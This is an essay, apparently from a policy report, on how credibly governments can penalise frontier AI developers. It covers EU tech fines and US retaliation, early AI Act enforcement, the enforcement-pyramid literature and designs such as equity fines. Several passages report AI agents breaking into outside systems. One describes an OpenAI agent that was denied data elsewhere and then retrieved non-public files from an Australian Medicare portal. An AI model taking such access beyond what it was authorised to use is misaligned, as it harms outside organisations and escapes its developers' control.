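The European Commission regularly fines American technology companies, and the Trump administration has treated the fines as a trade dispute. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its app-store rules and Meta €200 million over how it obtained consent for advertising, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026). Both fines came under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may treat competitors and users. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened the same day to open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

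The European Commission reportedly delayed fining Google by several days because its trade commissioner worried about the American reaction, but it did not withdraw the fine. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. The US trade representative's office then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and the State Department barred a former commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States.

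The same argument returned in July 2026, when the Commission fined Google another €890 million. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He said the United States would have the penalties "entirely reversed" and that he expected to add a substantial tariff, according to Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the decision.

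The Commission's persistence looks less bold when its fines are compared with the companies' size. According to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine*, an EU official told reporters that the July penalties were 0.22 percent of Google's annual revenue. The law allows up to 10 percent, about 45 times as much. The violations may have warranted a low fine, but one would also expect a fine of that size from a regulator that wants to enforce its law without starting a trade war.

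The Commission has gone further in ordering companies to change their conduct. In July 2026 it also ordered Google to open parts of its Android phone system to rival AI assistants and to share search data with competitors. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed and asked the court for interim relief. Such an order could cost Google more than the fine did. European companies also stand to gain from it, which gives the Commission a reason to accept some American anger.

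American retaliation has been less certain than the threats of it. Trump had promised to start the investigation immediately, but four months later, on 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to initiate it formally. Mason observes that Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others. On 24 September the Justice Department chose a milder form of support, asking to join X's court case against its fine, according to Lee's *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*. The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend its position in court, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

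A threat that may not be carried out can still influence the Commission, just as a small chance of ruin can deter a company. On 25 November the US trade representative proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on European goods because of excess manufacturing capacity, or 20 percent if the EU failed to satisfy Washington in talks or on existing commitments (National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026)). The proposal does not concern technology fines, but US officials could use the higher rate as pressure in other disputes.

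If the additional 5 percent applied to €500 billion of goods a year, roughly what the EU sold to the United States in 2024, the duties would come to €25 billion a year. If European exporters absorbed a fifth of that by cutting their prices, they would lose €5 billion a year, more than five times the July fine. Even a 10 percent chance of that outcome has an expected cost of €500 million a year.

### The AI Act's first four months

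The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Researchers and civil-society groups had already written to the Commission urging it to use the power. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes their argument that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances." One of the organisers said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

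The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked about security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were headed "Simple request for information".

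By October the Commission was investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This case was harder because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers these breaches. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market.

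Nobody can be sure which reading a court would accept. The official's version is appealing because a developer should not avoid responsibility for a break-in by calling it an experiment. But a company facing a large fine would certainly dispute the wording in court, and the Commission might prefer a clearer case for its first penalty.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions to find out how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said the first step was always a request for information and formal investigations could follow.

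The Commission was still gathering information on 24 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter urging European leaders to support every step up to fines and removing models from the market. By early December, no company had been fined or had a model removed.

Four months is too short to show that the Commission will not act. It began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in April 2023 and imposed the first fine, on X, only in December 2025. If the first AI fine also took 32 months, it would come in April 2029. By then the models involved would be obsolete, but Trump would also have left office.

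The later record under that law offers little evidence of strict enforcement. The Commission has made 20 preliminary findings of a violation but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two Chinese online marketplaces, AliExpress and Temu, account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines. Fear of the US government could explain the difference, but so could the marketplaces' conduct. The Commission says its decisions have to hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case against Meta after the company made concessions.

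### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After being denied data on another agency's site, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to an address for public reports of security weaknesses.

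Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable and complained directly to Sam Altman. He said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). The government also asked a taskforce to examine whether existing law was adequate for AI (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

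By 1 December, Information Age had listed no charge or fine among the consequences, only the taskforce, a rapid review and more support for an AI safety law that the government plans for 2027.

A prosecution would be difficult even if Australia had no reason to fear the United States. The portal held no personal records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as not particularly sensitive. Australian computer-crime law generally requires prosecutors to prove what a person knew or intended, and Marles said nobody had asked the agent to break in. That may be why the incident alarmed him, but it would also help OpenAI's defence.

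Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Australia banned social media for children under 16 despite complaints from American companies and the US government. The lack of a penalty in this case is therefore better evidence of a gap in Australian law than of fear of US retaliation. The planned law will be a clearer test, because lawmakers will have to decide how severely to punish foreign developers before they know which one will break the rules.

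### Dependence at home and retaliation from abroad

When a government punishes its own champion, the harm to the state (D) is mainly lost services, jobs and investment. When a foreign regulator punishes the same company, D also includes the probability of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. The regulator's country may lose little in services, jobs and investment but face a large expected loss from retaliation.

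Penalizing an American developer can provoke US retaliation and harm European users, but these risks depend differently on the size of the penalty. A fine does almost no harm to the developer's European customers, and the EU keeps the money. France's Europe minister described one large Google fine as "a new revenue stream", a remark that Townhall quotes as proof of bad faith. But even a mild penalty can lead to retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs over fines of well under 1 percent of revenue. Ordering a developer to withdraw its model would also harm European hospitals and companies, which would lose a service they use.

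Having a second supplier does not prevent retaliation, because retaliation depends on how much the home government wants to protect the company. A group of countries acting together would be harder to punish than Australia alone, and the EU can threaten tariffs of its own. Washington's threat also has to be believable, because American importers and consumers would pay part of any new tariff.

A home government may also protect some companies more than others. The Justice Department went to a European court on behalf of X, whose owner had made peace with Trump. Anthropic might get less help from an administration that excluded it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026. If the Commission wanted to minimize retaliation for its first AI fine, it would have a reason to choose the American developer that Washington liked least, even if another had committed a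 worse violation.

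## How does an unbelievable top sanction weaken the lower ones?

A developer that thinks the government would never suspend or revoke its licence has less reason to respond to warnings, orders and fines. The lower penalties still have some force, because some are expensive in themselves. But when they cost less than obeying would, the company's decision depends on what it expects to happen next.

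### Refusing an order

Suppose a regulator orders a developer to rebuild the security around its most powerful model, at a cost of $5 billion. The regulator would certainly notice a refusal. It can fine the developer a total of $0.7 billion for refusing, and its only remaining step after that is to suspend the developer's licence, which would cost the developer $10 billion.

The company works out its answer by starting from the last step. If it refuses, it pays $0.7 billion for certain and loses another $10 billion with probability q, the carry-through probability. In billions of dollars, it obeys only if

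0.7 + 10q > 5

which means that q has to exceed 43 percent. If the company puts q at 50 percent, refusing has an expected cost of $5.7 billion, so it builds the new security. If it puts q at 10 percent, refusing costs only $1.7 billion, so it pays the fines and carries on as before.

In the earlier licence example, a q of just over 4 percent was enough because the company stood to lose fifty times what it gained by violating. Here, suspension would cost the company only twice as much as obeying.

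Doubt about the suspension also weakens the steps that come before the order. Suppose the regulator first asks the company to adopt a smaller security package voluntarily, at a cost of $2 billion. A company that would obey the order accepts, because obeying would cost it $5 billion. A company that would refuse the order turns down the request too, because its expected cost of refusing is only $1.7 billion. The regulator may then blame its friendly approach, although the request failed because the company did not believe the threat of suspension two steps later.

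Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that removing the severe penalties from the top of the enforcement pyramid makes persuasion less promising.

### Bargaining over a settlement

Most disputes with regulators end in a settlement, and a company will not agree to one that costs more than it expects to lose if the talks fail. In the example, a company that puts q at 50 percent would accept any settlement up to $5 billion, the cost of obeying the order. At 10 percent it would accept no more than $1.7 billion. Doubt about suspension therefore lowers the settlement by up to $3.3 billion, even before anyone attempts a suspension. In 2012, HSBC negotiated an improvement to a supposedly final offer, which is consistent with this.

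A company can also gain by stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms often do better by negotiating than by complying at once, because negotiating postpones the expense and may win concessions. For a company that pays 10 percent a year for capital, postponing a $5 billion expense by one year saves about $0.5 billion. Ayres and Braithwaite propose raising the penalties and inspecting more often for as long as the company holds out. This works only if the company believes the penalties will keep rising, so a doubtful top sanction makes stalling more attractive.

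### When a fine becomes a price

If nothing follows a fine, the company can treat it as the price of ignoring the rule. Paying a $0.7 billion fine instead of following an order that would cost $5 billion saves the company $4.3 billion. If the threat of suspension is believable, the same fine serves as a warning that the company still has to obey and that refusing again will bring a harsher penalty.

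Losing that warning can change arguments inside the company. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators have more effect by strengthening the employees who want to obey the law than by punishing directly. They quote an administrator who said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." The head of security at an AI developer may need similar help. If the directors do not believe that refusing the order would endanger the licence, she can justify spending $5 billion only by pointing to a $0.7 billion fine.

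Frequent small fines may also make companies less willing to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite say the US workplace-safety regulator's "flea-bite fines" antagonised firms without frightening them. They support this with psychological research in which rewards, deadlines and surveillance reduced people's later motivation. Much of that research involved children and students, so it is weak evidence about how a corporate board would react to a fine.

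### Officials who never take the first step

An official who doubts that ministers would allow a suspension may not issue the order. If the company refuses to comply and the government backs down, every other developer learns that the threat was empty. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency with enormous but rarely used powers may lose in court or give in politically the first time it tries to use them.

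Suppose that the agency would gain 3 units from forcing the developer to obey, but would lose 5 units of authority over other companies if it backed down in public. The official will begin a case only if the chance of seeing it through exceeds 62.5 percent. Below that, the official only sends a letter, and the developer avoids even the fines that the agency could easily have collected. The expected cost of refusing, $1.7 billion at a q of 10 percent, then drops towards zero.

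Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), which summarises a systematic review of research on responsive regulation, reports that regulators may choose easy cases over hard ones. Easy cases take less effort, and officials know they are more likely to make mistakes in complex ones. A regulator could therefore fine many small companies while avoiding the developers that could do the most damage.

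Some agencies bluff instead. In Hawkins's study of British water-pollution inspectors, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, fines were so low that inspectors talked about the humiliation of a court appearance and the bad publicity. They tried to make prosecution seem inevitable for anyone who kept refusing to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff could last long in a country as litigious as the United States. Bluffing would be especially fragile against a few AI developers with large legal departments, since any one of them could expose the bluff to the rest.

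### The reward for being hard to replace

The example also shows how much being indispensable is worth to a developer. A developer that expects a 50 percent chance of suspension obeys the order and spends $5 billion. If it could reduce that chance to 10 percent, the order would cost it only $1.7 billion in expectation. It would therefore pay up to $3.3 billion to become that much harder to suspend, and it would benefit again from each later costly order.

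The developer could sell to the defence ministry at a loss, or design its tools so that customers would struggle to switch to a rival's model, and neither step would necessarily break the law.

This motive is hard to prove, because a military contract also brings in revenue and experience. The motive weakens when the lower penalties are large enough. If the fines for refusing came to $6 billion, the company would obey the order whether or not it was indispensable, and reducing q would save it nothing.

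### Penalties that need no support from the top

Courts can enforce many lower penalties without affecting a company's licence. If a developer refuses to pay a fine, the government can obtain a judgment and seize money from the developer's bank accounts. If the developer disobeys a court order, the judge can hold it in contempt, fine it for every day of disobedience and, in serious cases, jail the executives responsible. Customers would barely notice these penalties. At $100 million a day, contempt fines would pass the $5 billion cost of obeying in less than two months.

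The agency still has to ask the court for help, and an official who fears the confrontation may not ask. Appeals can postpone payment for years. A judge may also hesitate to keep raising a fine once it threatens the company's survival, because the fine would then do the same harm as the suspension.

A legislature can also raise the ordinary fines. The table shows how large their total would have to be for the company in the example to obey.

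| Company's estimate of q for suspension | Fines needed |
|---|---|
| 43 percent | $0.7 billion |
| 25 percent | $2.5 billion |
| 10 percent | $4 billion |
| Zero | $5 billion |

For a developer with revenue of $70 billion, the maximum European fine is $2.1 billion. A fine of that size would lower the required q from 43 to 29 percent, but a company that estimates q at 10 percent would still refuse.

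A field experiment with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that fear of ordinary penalties can influence companies even when they face no drastic sanction. *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule that requires building contractors to obtain a certificate before they disturb lead paint in older homes. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $40,576, but the EPA seldom inspected contractors. In early 2023, it sent one of four letters to each of 20,000 contractors in California and no letter to another 5,000.

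One letter explained the rule. Another added that the EPA prioritised inspections of uncertified firms and that many inspected firms paid penalties. The remaining two appealed to business opportunities or to the health of the community. The letter about inspections led to the most certifications overall, although the EPA had not increased its inspections. It did better than the plain letter only among contractors who had never held a certificate.

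The effect was small in absolute terms. Within four months, 736 of the 25,000 contractors (about 3 percent) had obtained a certificate, although some of the others may not have done work the rule covers. A letter would probably influence a large AI developer less, because its lawyers can find out how often the agency inspects.

### How closer inspection adds force to a small fine

Supervision can also make a limited fine more effective. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington sought to explain this with a model in which the regulator treats companies differently according to their record.

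Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $10 million a year, and the law caps the fine for a violation at $15 million. If the regulator has a 50 percent chance of inspecting each company every year, a violator expects to pay $7.5 million. Violating is cheaper than complying, so every company violates.

Now suppose the regulator divides the companies into an ordinary group and a strict group. Each company in the ordinary group has a 25 percent chance of being inspected in a given year, and the regulator moves any violators it finds there to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50 percent and violators pay the full $15 million. A company in the strict group that passes an inspection returns to the ordinary group.

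A company does best by violating in the ordinary group and complying in the strict one. It spends an average of four years in the ordinary group before an inspector catches it, then two years in the strict group before it passes an inspection. So it pays for compliance in two years out of six, which averages $3.3 million a year. If it kept violating in the strict group, it would stay there and pay an average of $7.5 million a year in fines.

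In any single year in the strict group, complying costs a company more than the expected fine, but it complies because a clean inspection lets it return to lighter supervision. Harrington called this effect enforcement leverage. In the example, companies comply a third of the time instead of never, and the regulator inspects a third of companies each year instead of half.

This kind of leverage suits companies that a government is reluctant to close, because inspectors can visit a developer more often without interrupting its customers' service. But at these inspection rates, and ignoring interest, the fine in the strict group must still exceed about $6.7 million, compared with $20 million if the regulator had only one group. Fines worth 14 percent of the cost of obeying, like those for refusing the $5 billion order, would be too small even with two groups. Complying only a third of the time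 is also a poor result when a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants play regulated companies. Their behaviour changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, which the study attributed to limits on people's ability to calculate. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the model's result depends on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Neither assumption is safe for AI developers, which are few and very different from one another.

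*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the same puzzle, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A powerful developer with a bad record would face more inspections under Harrington's explanation, but under this one it might use its good behaviour in one area to obtain tolerance in another.

### Would more steps in the middle help?

Ayres and Braithwaite considered regulators whose only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that a regulator could do it only for an extraordinary offence. The station knows this, so it ignores the threat in ordinary cases. They compared such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. They also noted that juries may refuse to convict when they think the mandatory sentence is too harsh.

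They recommended enough intermediate sanctions to give the regulator an acceptable response to each level of offence. In the example, the regulator could add a one-year block on the developer's new models between the fines and the suspension. If the block would cost the company $6 billion and the company thought there was an 80 percent chance of it, refusing the order would have an expected cost of 0.7 + 0.8 × 6, or $5.5 billion. The company would therefore obey even if it thought suspension impossible.

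Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a more severe penalty at the top of the pyramid would let agencies settle more cases by persuasion. But they accepted that firms would probably disregard a maximum penalty that the agency lacked the political capacity to impose. By their own account, then, a more severe maximum helps only if the government could plausibly use it.

They thought a range of sanctions would also help a regulator bluff, because even a large company would find it expensive to work out which ones the regulator could really use. That may be less true of AI developers, which talk to ministers regularly and can see how the government treated the few other companies in their position.

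Braithwaite's earlier research with Peter Grabosky on 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers but dealt gently with companies. Some of these agencies could take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but they hardly ever did. Companies may have obeyed because they feared those powers, or the agencies may have found the powers too drastic to use. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show how effective the agencies were.

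Critics doubt that regulators can move up and down the pyramid of sanctions as the theory requires. Baldwin and Black (2007) argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* that a regulator has to respond to other things besides a firm's attitude, including the institutions around the regulator and the way its different tools work. Adding a middle sanction helps little if the ministers who would block a suspension would block that sanction too.

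*Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) tested whether inspectors could apply the theory, using observations, interviews and a survey. Inspectors treated comparable cases differently, and obstacles kept them from using the approach they thought most suitable. Companies also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended to be. An inspector who meant to start gently could therefore provoke the resistance that a gentle start was supposed to avoid.

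Escalation is also difficult when different authorities control different steps. Regulatory Frontlines describes the shift from one authority to another as the main challenge in applying the pyramid. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, only the secretary of commerce could order a shutdown, so a company that ignored fines won by a state attorney general would not automatically move closer to one.

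### What happened when researchers tested the pyramid

The most direct test comes from *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), in which Nielsen and Parker surveyed large Australian businesses about the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. The survey measured how businesses perceived the regulator's reactions to their behaviour during investigations, and how they reacted in turn. They tested two versions of responsive regulation theory. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator rewards cooperation with leniency and answers resistance with tougher treatment. The "restorative justice" version puts more emphasis on repairing harm and encouraging the offender to take responsibility.

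The survey found little sign that tit for tat happened in practice. Where it did, there was a little evidence that it improved companies' behaviour but none that it improved their attitudes. Restorative treatment had clearer effects on attitudes but did not change behaviour. If regulators seldom escalate as the theory recommends, the survey provides little evidence of what would happen if they did. It also relied on what companies said about themselves and the regulator.

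Parker and Nielsen (2011) used the same survey in *The Fels Effect* to ask whether the regulator's reputation mattered. Its former chairman, Allan Fels, had publicised enforcement cases aggressively, partly to make businesses fear the consequences of breaking the law. The survey took place in 2004 and 2005, shortly after he retired, and 999 businesses replied.

Companies that saw the regulator as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Those that thought it both strong and fair did better still and had more favourable attitudes towards compliance, but they were a minority. Parker and Nielsen thought that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. Companies with good compliance departments may also have had better experiences with the regulator, so the regulator's reputation may not have caused all of the difference.

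Evidence from more countries and industries is also inconclusive. Regulatory Frontlines summarises a review that began with more than 1,000 journal articles, only 30 of which directly measured how well the theory performed. Those 30 covered 24 separate examples. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no clear difference or the result depended on how officials applied it. Half of the favourable findings included no numbers, and many studies covered only the first few years.

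*Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* (2017) describes one of the favourable examples, in which Florida tax officials worked with businesses that had stolen or evaded sales tax and postponed harsher penalties for those that cooperated. The state's tax revenue increased. But a state can close an ordinary shop without harming the economy, so these businesses had good reason to believe that harsher penalties would follow if they didn't cooperate.

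None of these studies compared similar companies that differed only in whether they believed the top sanction. The 43 percent threshold follows from the example's assumptions, but it remains uncertain how much a doubtful top sanction weakens real enforcement.

### Punishment is easiest after a disaster

A government's willingness to punish also changes over time. In the earlier example, the government would lose 10 units by letting a developer keep its licence after a violation and 50 by revoking it. After an AI accident that killed hundreds of people, voters might be so angry that the government would lose 80 units by being lenient. It would then revoke the licence, even if the army depended on the company as much as before.

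Ayres and Braithwaite describe several American agencies whose enforcement fell sharply in the early 1980s and then rebounded. Federal enforcement under the Clean Water Act dropped to 27 percent of its 1977 peak by 1982. The drop provoked a backlash, and by 1984 enforcement was 30 percent above that peak. The workplace-safety regulator imposed no penalties over $100,000 in President Reagan's first term but 57 in his second. Congress also increased the safety budget for the nuclear weapons industry after a safety scandal. Political opposition caused much of this change, so the figures do not isolate the effect of accidents.

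Regulatory Frontlines notes that a regulator can face severe criticism and pressure to become tougher after an incident linked to gentle enforcement. The sudden change may then destroy the trust officials had built with companies, and it comes too late to prevent the accident that prompted it. The FAA, for example, let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first fatal crash and grounded it after the second.

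The violations that punishment is supposed to stop usually happen before an accident and attract less attention than one. A skipped safety test may injure nobody, and a regulator that discovers it can point only to a danger that might never have caused harm. Public anger then adds little to the case for punishment, but closing the company would do as much damage as it would after an accident.

Suppose skipping a test gains a developer $2 billion but creates a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the public $1 trillion. The government would revoke the developer's $100 billion licence after a disaster, but would do nothing if it discovered the skipped test before one happened. The developer's expected loss is 0.5 percent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it skips the test. The expected harm to the public is $5 billion, two and a half times the developer's gain. The threat of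 revocation would stop the developer only if the chance of disaster exceeded 2 percent. If developers skipped ten such tests, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 percent.

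## Can severe sanctions be made believable?

Severe sanctions become more believable when the government can punish a developer's owners and managers without cutting off its customers. Revoking a licence hurts all of them. A better design lowers D, the damage to the state, while keeping S, the company's loss, high enough to deter. Several designs do this in theory, but governments have tried few of them on AI developers.

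### Halting one model or training run

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but left the rest of the company running. A government could do even less immediate harm by stopping a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, because customers would keep the models they already use. The developer would lose time.

A three-month halt could set an AI developer back by much more than three months. A former employee of a frontier AI company, writing as jhallard in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, expects a model to fall behind the best competitors within about three months. A lead also tends to grow, because the best model attracts users, who supply training data and revenue for more computers. If the halted developer never caught up, the sanction could do more damage than the government intended. This argument rests on an insider's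 reasoning rather than measurement.

A developer might also get around a narrow order. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. What a system can do depends partly on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses to answer. If a regulator stopped one training run, the company could use the same methods in another, so the order would have to cover successors too. Inspectors would need access to the company's research to enforce it. Halting a model is also a poor response to some violations, such as failing to protect research secrets from theft.

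### Capping computing power

A regulator could instead cap the computing power a developer uses for training and research at its current level, without restricting the computers that serve customers. This would resemble the limit on Wells Fargo's growth. If two developers start with the same amount of computing power and one triples its amount in a year, the capped one will end the year with a third as much as its rival.

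A cap could still hurt other companies. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. If a cap left a developer paying for computers it could not use, the developer might default, and its suppliers and their lenders would share the loss. The regulator could reduce that risk by letting the developer rent its spare computers to rivals.

Computing power is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training limit should count the computing used to create artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Counting all of a developer's chips would avoid these questions, but the developer could then speed up its research by using chips that had been serving customers. Any cap would also weaken as researchers found ways to get better models from the same chips.

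### Fines paid in new shares

Cash fines have a limit that the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap. If a company is unlikely to be caught, a fine has to be many times what the company gained to deter it, and the company may not have that much cash. Officials may then accept less to avoid ruining it. When the chipmaker Hynix pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 2005, the minimum fine under sentencing guidelines was $268 million, but Hynix agreed to pay $185 million over five years, without interest.

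In 1981 Coffee proposed an equity fine, which a company pays by creating new shares and giving them to a fund for crime victims. Suppose a developer worth $965 billion has 900 million shares, each worth about $1,072, and a court orders it to give the fund 100 million new shares, a tenth of the enlarged total. If the company is still worth $965 billion, each share falls to $965 and the fund's shares are worth $96.5 billion. The original shareholders have lost that amount, but the developer has the same cash, staff and computers as before.

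This loss is almost as large as the $100 billion loss from revocation in the earlier licence example, so the developer in that example would again comply if it estimated the carry-through probability, q, at just over 4 percent. But q should be much higher for an equity fine, because no hospital or army unit would lose its service.

Coffee noted that a young company may have little cash but a high share price, because investors expect large profits later. An equity fine, unlike a cash fine, can reach those future profits. He also expected equity fines to worry managers, because their own shares would lose value and they might lose their jobs if a rival bought the fund's block of shares and took over the company. For repeat offenders, he suggested fines of 1 percent of the shares, then 5 percent, then 20 percent. A later version of the proposal, on Oxford Law Blogs (2021), gives the example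 of a $50 billion company paying 15 percent of its value in shares.

Companies with debts have a reason not to pay fines with new shares voluntarily, as Atkinson (2019) shows in *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure*. Suppose a company owes lenders 60, and its assets will be worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. On average the shareholders get 45 and the lenders 55. If the company sells a fifth of its assets to pay a fine of 20, the rest will be worth 120 or 40. The shareholders then get 30 on average and the lenders 50, so the lenders have paid a quarter of the fine. Workers in the part of the business that was sold may lose their jobs. If the company had to pay with new shares worth 20, its shareholders would bear the whole cost. Atkinson recommends requiring companies to issue shares to pay their penalties.

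### Objections to the equity fine

Some shareholders will have bought their shares after the violation and gained nothing from it. Coffee answered that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, while most workers have only one job. He also expected investors who faced such losses to demand better controls. This argument is reasonable for large investment funds, but less so for small investors who put their savings into Anthropic's flotation.

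Coffee was less worried about companies' ability to raise money, because few were selling new shares when he wrote. AI developers depend on such sales. If the share price falls by 10 percent, a developer has to sell 11 percent more shares to raise the same sum. Its researchers may also own shares, and jhallard expects those who joined for the money to look for other jobs if their shares lose too much value. One fine of 10 percent might not drive many away, but a series of increasing fines could.

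Giving the new shares to the government would make it a part-owner of the company it regulates. If it held a tenth of the shares, it would lose $10 billion from any later sanction that reduced the company's value by $100 billion. That would raise D and make the next sanction less believable. Officials could also use their votes to demand things unrelated to the violation, such as different terms for a military contract.

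Coffee's solution was an independent trustee with a duty to get the best return for crime victims and to diversify the fund, so the trustee would eventually sell most of the shares. Selling $96.5 billion of shares could take a long time, since Anthropic's record flotation raised $81.3 billion. Removing the shares' voting rights would prevent political interference until the sale, but it would also remove the takeover threat that Coffee hoped would discipline managers.

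Scotland and Australia formally studied the equity fine, but by 2022 the United States had taken no step towards it. The case for it therefore depends on theory. An American court would probably need a new statute to impose an equity fine.

### Penalties on executives

A company can keep serving its customers while a court fines its chief executive or sends her to prison. Executives also usually gain less from a violation than the company does, so a smaller penalty can deter them.

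But an employer can put pressure on the same people. Coffee imagined a manager who thinks a conviction would be three times as bad as losing his job. He sees a 25 percent chance of conviction if he breaks the law and a 75 percent chance of dismissal if he refuses. The expected harm to him is the same either way, so a slightly higher chance of dismissal would lead him to break the law. Penalties therefore also need to reach the directors who set his targets.

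Coffee later suggested that courts limit share-based pay at convicted companies for a period. He gave the example of the drug company Valeant, whose chief executive received no performance shares if shareholders' three-year return was below 15 percent, but more than 1.2 million shares if the return reached 45 percent. Taking away such rewards would hurt the senior managers who could have prevented the violation without hurting customers.

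Prosecutors often struggle to prove who was responsible. They charged a former Boeing test pilot with fraud over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record who made each consequential decision, and who challenged it, before acting on it. The record would cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run, as well as the final release. It would help prosecutors trace responsibility upwards, although executives might respond by keeping their doubts out of writing.

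A government might also resist banning an executive it considered essential to a national champion.

### Keeping replacements ready

A government can also make revocation less harmful by preparing customers to switch. It could require essential users to test a second supplier's model regularly and to sign contracts that let them take their data and instructions with them. The armed forces could split their orders between two developers, as the Air Force once split its satellite launches.

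In the earlier example, the government would lose 50 units by revoking a licence, assuming customers needed a year to switch, and 10 units by relenting. Suppose 40 of the 50 units come from the armed forces, hospitals and banks. If they could switch in four weeks, the loss from these customers would fall to about 3 units, and the total loss from revoking the licence would fall to 13. The government would still relent, but a slightly worse violation would change its decision.

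Few customers will prepare enough on their own to switch AI suppliers. A bank that keeps a second supplier ready pays the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a more believable threat. The government therefore has to pay for some of the preparation or make it compulsory. It also has to check that rivals have enough computers to take on the new customers, because a second contract doesn't help if that supplier has no spare capacity.

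### Putting someone else in charge

A court can appoint a monitor to watch how a company is run, or a receiver to run it in place of its managers. *Preventing Crime by Reforming Corporations Rather than Fining Them* proposes replacing corporate fines entirely with compulsory reform, because a company facing a large fine may spend money on hiding its misconduct instead of preventing it. Raising S can therefore lead the company to reduce p, the chance of detection.

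Monitoring does little harm to customers, but it may cost the company too little to deter violations. A developer that gained $2 billion from a violation would still profit if five years of monitoring cost it $200 million. Appointing a receiver is a more serious threat, because the managers lose control and the owners may be forced to sell. The best-tested version of this approach comes from banking.

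### Living wills and resolution

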